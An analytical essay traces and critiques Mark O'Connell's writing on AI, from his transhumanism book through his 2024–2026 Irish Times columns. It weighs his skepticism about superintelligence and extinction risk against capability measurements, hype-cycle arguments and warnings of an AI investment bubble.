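O'Connell told Roy (2018), in *Irish author Mark O'Connell enters the weird world of real-life cyber-humans*, that the whole movement had taken over "yearnings and anxieties" from religion. This reading suits Kurzweil's hopes for the universe, but his forecast about computers can turn out right or wrong whatever longing lies behind it, and his date of 2045 makes it easier to check. Moments earlier, O'Connell had credited Kurzweil with "a relatively impressive record" of predicting technological change. The reviewer for the Los Angeles Review of Books found some of O'Connell's comparisons elegant but couldn't forgive his "heavy-handedness" about religion.

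O'Connell told Gaffney that Elon Musk wanted to lay a fine mesh, known as neural lace, over the brain to join human consciousness to a superintelligent AI. Musk believed that AI would soon make people obsolete unless they merged with it. O'Connell objected that the plan makes sense only if you see people as machines, a view he called "dangerously reductive".

Musk could have wanted people to merge with machines because he feared the machines, not because he admired them. In 2014 he had tweeted his hope that people were not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then has no further use, so he seems to have feared that people would be discarded. There is more reason to doubt that the merger would protect anyone. If the machine did nearly all the thinking, the person attached to it might have little control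 over what they did together, and someone would still have to give the machine the right goal.

### People who are not yet born

O'Connell raised his moral objection when Penguin Random House asked whether transhumanists cared much about contemporary problems. "The short answer is no," he said. They set climate change aside partly because plenty of people were already working on it. He traced this attitude to the principle that people yet to be born matter as much as people who already exist. Since the future could hold an enormous number of people, anyone who accepts the principle has a reason to put preventing extinction ahead of almost everything else. O'Connell granted that this reasoning made "a kind of sense" to a utilitarian. But he found it hard to care about people born in a hundred years when others were suffering now, and he allowed that this might be "morally a bit dubious".

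One reply is that extinction would also kill everyone now alive. The world had about 7.5 billion people in 2017. If AI had a one in a hundred chance of killing them all, the expected loss was 75 million lives, not counting future generations. Soares expected to be among the dead himself. The calculation depends on the one in a hundred estimate, and O'Connell could fairly have asked how anyone would arrive at it.

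Counting future people makes more difference when comparing a disaster that kills everybody with one that leaves survivors to rebuild. In the extract, O'Connell notes with some irony that the researchers set annihilation apart from "mere catastrophes like climate change or nuclear war". A war that kills nine people in ten is nearly as bad as extinction to someone who counts only the living, but far less bad to someone who also counts all their possible descendants. O'Connell's suspicion is most persuasive here, because counting those descendants could make a nuclear war seem secondary.

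O'Connell had less evidence that concern for future people was drawing help away from the living. Soares told him that fewer than ten people worked full time on AI safety, while billions of dollars went into building AI. By calling the problem underserved, Soares meant that one more person could do the most good there, and someone can believe that and still think climate change matters. O'Connell's criticism fits Peter Thiel better, because Thiel complained that people spent "way too much time thinking about climate change".

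It also limits the case O'Connell can make about his own greatest fear, climate change. Much of the damage from today's emissions will fall on people who aren't born yet. If he can't care much about anyone alive in a hundred years, he has to argue from the harm done within his son's lifetime, which may well be enough. To count the later harm too, he needs the principle he found so strange in the transhumanists.

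## His view of AI from 2020 to 2026

O'Connell's second book, *Notes from an Apocalypse*, moved from people who hope to live forever to people preparing for collapse. Interviewers gave AI little prominence when they introduced the book. Business Post's *Back to the future*, an interview about both books, opens with reasons for dread that include global warming, Brexit, Trump, QAnon and a pandemic, but not AI. The list is the interviewer's, but it fits what O'Connell had said in 2017, when climate change frightened him more than machines did. AI is also absent from the subjects listed for Science Disrupt's *Finding Humanity in the Apocalypse with Mark O’Connell*, a podcast from June 2020, which are privilege, decency, purpose and who gets to write about science.

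By 2024 AI was a regular subject of his newspaper columns. In *Elon Musk sees humanity’s purpose as a facilitator of superintelligent AI* (The Irish Times, 2025), he looked back on the research for his first book. In 2014 and 2015, he wrote, AI was "largely an abstract concept for society at large", and people had no real sense of how quickly it would come to define the world. Ideas that seemed eccentric then, even in Silicon Valley, were now common there. The speed of change had surprised him, but over the same years he grew more certain that the largest predictions about AI were wrong.

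### Harm in the present

By April 2024, O'Connell had stopped taking the extinction warning seriously. In *The machine does it coldly*, O'Connell (2024) called it "Terminator-esque" and "palpably absurd", though in 2017 he had told Vice that the people who worried about AI were not imagining Terminator-like malice. He did not answer Stuart Russell's example of the cancer cure in the column. He found the accelerationists, who expect AI to bring endless abundance, just as implausible, and noted that he was "neither a technologist nor a futurist".

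His main complaint was that both camps ignored what AI was already doing. The Israeli magazine +972 had reported that an army system called Lavender scored the 2.3 million people of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and identified some 37,000 potential targets. One officer described spending 20 seconds on each target and adding only "a stamp of approval". The Israel Defence Forces denied using AI to identify terrorists and said Lavender was only a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

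O'Connell concluded that AI is a tool the powerful use to serve their interests. On this view, the danger is that a machine's owners will get what they want, whereas Russell feared they would get something else. Both can happen, and Lavender, as +972 described it, involves some of both dangers. People decided how many civilians the army could kill along with each target, so O'Connell was right to blame them rather than the software. But an officer with 20 seconds per target is hardly checking the machine's work, and Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 about machines that act too fast for people to interfere. An army that stops checking because checking is slow may well do the same with a more capable system.

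He also wrote that the people who fear extinction "have nothing to say" about Gaza. If he is right, that is a serious criticism of their priorities, but it isn't evidence about what a more powerful AI would do.

### Transcripts and glue

Two months later, in The Irish Times' *AI has its strong points. Intelligence isn’t one of them* (2024), he praised a transcription app he had gone back to after almost two years. It now arranged his interviews under headings and wrote a "startlingly accurate" summary, and he was "pretty amazed" by how much it had improved. He noted, with some unease, that other people had earned money doing this work.

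He still thought that companies had "wildly oversold" large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, which learn from huge amounts of text. His evidence was Google's new AI search summaries. One had recommended adding glue to pizza sauce, apparently because of an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. He preferred "applied statistics", the name that the science fiction writer Ted Chiang had suggested for AI.

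The glue mistake was a fair reason not to trust Google's summaries in June 2024, but a poor guide to what such programs would be able to do later. He had just seen from the app how much they could improve in two years, and he recorded that improvement, but he based his verdict on the mistakes.

Some of his other objections don't depend on AI being bad at anything. A list of his columns in The Irish Times includes one from July 2025 whose headline likens writing an essay with ChatGPT to lifting weights with a forklift. The comparison is a good one, whoever wrote it, because a forklift is stronger than any athlete but won't help anyone get fit. *There's nothing magical or airy about artificial intelligence* (The Irish Times, 2025) attacks the industry, calling AI "a machine of exploitation" and pointing to the data centres around Dublin. That criticism would also apply to much more capable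 AI.

### "Fully sentient"

O'Connell's best-known dismissal of superintelligence is his Irish Times article *You don’t think Jesus Christ could return as AI?*, published on 28 December 2025. Joe Rogan, the host of *The Joe Rogan Experience*, had suggested on a podcast that Jesus might return as an AI, since Jesus had a virgin mother and nothing is "more virgin than a computer". O'Connell wondered whether this was too stupid to think about, but decided it was a more lurid version of what technologists had been saying for years. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who pioneered neural networks, had spoken of AI's "godlike" capacities, and Elon Musk had compared its unchecked acceleration to the creation of a "digital God". O'Connell called Rogan's prophecy "the market made god" because some large corporation would own the AI Christ.

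He then defined artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he equated with superintelligence, as "a fully sentient AI that surpasses human cognition in every respect". He wrote that AGI was hardly more plausible than the second coming.

Nine months earlier, in *AI is already a focus of endless delusion* (The Irish Times, 2025), he had defined AGI as the level at which a machine can do almost any cognitive task at least as well as people can. He didn't mention sentience, the capacity to feel. Adding sentience to the definition makes AGI much easier to dismiss, because nobody knows how to build a machine that feels or how to tell whether they have succeeded. But an AI doesn't need feelings to take someone's job or, as in Russell's example, to kill every cancer patient.

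The words "in every respect" cause a similar problem. In the March column O'Connell made fun of an AI's clumsy imitation of a Baroque chamber piece. An AI that surpassed people at science, strategy and persuasion but still wrote bad chamber music wouldn't meet his December definition, yet it could be extremely dangerous. He had also complained in March that the history of AI was one of continually redefining intelligence to suit whatever machines could do. By December his own definition had become harder for machines to meet.

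In his defence, he was writing about people who do imagine a new kind of being. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier had described a lunch in Palo Alto at which young AI scientists said it was unethical to have a "bio baby", because parents become committed to their child instead of to the AI of the future. O'Connell found the story unsettling. His definition fits those scientists but not Russell, who wanted to keep a powerful machine under human control.

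O'Connell may have been too quick to count Musk among those who welcome a successor to humanity. In April 2025 he quoted Musk as saying that humanity increasingly appeared to be "a biological bootloader for digital superintelligence", and took this as a sign of contempt for human beings. But in 2014 Musk had hoped that this was not so, and his later remark may express resignation rather than contempt.

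### Warnings that raise money

In the Rogan column, O'Connell called superintelligence a "chimera", an empty idea useful to "AI hypemen" because they needed ever more capital. In his column of 19 September 2026, *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*, O'Connell (2026) made the same charge about predictions of doom. According to the newspaper's summary, apocalyptic ideas feed a "viciously recursive AI hype cycle" and serve the industry's demand for investment.

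Several other writers were making similar arguments that autumn. Jacob Coxon, who had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, had told the television interviewer Anderson Cooper that humans might not be here in five years. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, replied that Cooper needn't worry about that scenario, and that constant focus on end-of-the-world fantasies had made AI's real harms worse. He also defended Coxon against personal attacks and thought some of what Coxon said was true. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, called extinction a story that the AI industry had imposed.

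In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour explained that a warning about AI could attract money because a technology powerful enough to destroy everyone also sounds worth a massive share of society's resources. Two years earlier, a Financial Times writer who had been trying out smart glasses thought people might wait more patiently for AI to become useful if they had not heard so often that it could kill them (The Irish Times, 2024). Both could be right, because warnings that put off consumers may still excite investors.

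Anthropic raised $107 billion when it listed its shares, beating SpaceX's record, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland's AI power list*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, is among the keywords of O'Connell's September column. Talk of extinction evidently didn't deter investors, but it is unclear whether it attracted them, since they may simply have liked the product.

An article in UnHerd, also critical of AI safety, argues that the main sponsors of the idea of an imminent transformation are groups aligned with effective altruism, not the companies' marketing departments. It cites the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt's 2023 estimate that donors had given $500 million to build up the field, and adds that the sum has since doubled. Donors who fund a warning are not raising capital for data centres, but their warning might still help the companies unintentionally, which is enough for O'Connell's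 argument.

In March 2025, O'Connell didn't accuse the companies' leaders of lying. He thought that hype made their businesses more valuable, but it was "pretty clear" to him that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman believed in AGI. Sincere beliefs still deserve extra scrutiny when the people who hold them get rich from them. It makes sense to discount what companies say about their own products, both warnings and promises, and to look for evidence elsewhere. Wiener, Russell and Nate Soares had no AI company to fund when they gave their warnings. They may all be wrong, but O'Connell would need to show that by addressing their arguments.

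The cycle he describes could even make the predictions more accurate. Predictions attract investment, which pays for more computing power. That has helped produce better models, which make the next predictions easier to believe. Unlike the second coming, a very capable machine is something investment might bring about.

### The record of late 2026

Three days after O'Connell's September column, Linehan (2026) complained in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, also in The Irish Times, that media coverage of the debate left people "uncomfortably short on answers". Two answers to the narrower question of what AI can do came in November.

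One came from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It measures progress by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model can complete half the time. In March 2025, when O'Connell was doubting that superhuman AI would arrive within a couple of years, the figure was about an hour. METR's report of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, put public models at up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. METR found that the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months. Another year at that rate would bring a tenfold increase, to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. The trend may not last, and the tasks are largely in software, where answers are often easy to check. Success half the time is also not good enough for many jobs.

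The other was an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. The proof didn't fit O'Connell's March 2025 description of language models as "a kind of luxury search engine with a tendency to make things up", because a search engine can't find a proof that nobody has written.

Neither result shows that a machine can feel or that it surpasses people in every respect, so they don't establish superintelligence as O'Connell defined it in December. But they make his comparison with the second coming untenable if superintelligence means only an AI far beyond human ability across virtually all mental tasks. People can reasonably disagree about whether or when such a machine will arrive, but they now have measurements to argue about. O'Connell couldn't have known of either result when he wrote the two columns,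 but his 2017 remark to Vice that AI beyond human ability was on the horizon now looks more plausible than the view that replaced it.

His doubts about extinction are easier to defend. Russell's argument that a very capable machine could kill everyone also requires that people give the machine the wrong goal and can't correct it in time, and a proof about prime numbers has little bearing on either condition.

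### The crash he expects

In his December column, O'Connell predicted an economic disaster. He wrote that the world's investors had staked far too much on a few AI companies with no obvious way of ever making a profit, and that any apocalypse would come from the collapse of an economy held together by belief in a fantasy.

He was right about how much depended on a few companies. According to American Affairs' *Understanding the LLM Bubble* (2026), seven companies closely linked to AI produced 80 percent of the US stock market's growth across much of 2025. Their value had risen by $16 trillion in three years, to a third of the value of all listed American companies. Not all of the article's figures are reliable, since it also says that data centre investment is a larger share of GDP than all consumer spending. That can't be true, and the article probably means a larger share of GDP growth.

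His remark about profitability was too sweeping. Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia, which account for much of the market's value, were already making large profits when he wrote. It is less clear whether the new spending on AI will pay for itself. In a working paper for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, the economist Storm argues that it won't. He expects the $5 trillion of data centre investment planned for 2026 to 2030 to fail because the cost of running the models will keep rising faster than the revenue they bring in, and warns that heavy borrowing will worsen the damage. Almost a year after O'Connell's column, McWilliams (2026), in *The economics of the AI boom are actually quite old-fashioned*, was still asking whether the sector could keep getting credit when it had so far earned so little relative to its spending.

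The Bank of England shares part of the worry. Reuters's *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* reported in late November 2026 that the Bank had warned that borrowing for AI was adding to the risks in the global financial system. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in a company that then spends the money on its chips, so trouble at one firm quickly spreads to the other. The Bank also thought that some share prices looked stretched and depended on AI delivering the expected profits.

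That supports O'Connell on the debt and on the market's dependence on AI, but it is a warning about risk, not a forecast of collapse. It doesn't support his claim that the underlying technology is a fantasy, though his economic argument doesn't need that claim. A crash requires only that profits arrive later than lenders expect, or go to someone else. Shares in internet companies collapsed in 2000, but the internet still went on to change most people's working lives. Investors in AI could likewise lose a lot of money while the models continue to improve.

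The economic warning is harder to reconcile with his older fear about jobs. In April 2024 he still wrote that AI might obliterate "entire sections of the employment economy" because the powerful would use it to cut their labour costs. If AI can replace workers on that scale, employers should be willing to pay a great deal for it, and its makers could become profitable. He could answer that competition will hold the price of AI down, so that employers keep the savings while the companies that built it go bankrupt. Workers who had lost their jobs to AI could then lose their pensions in the crash as well.
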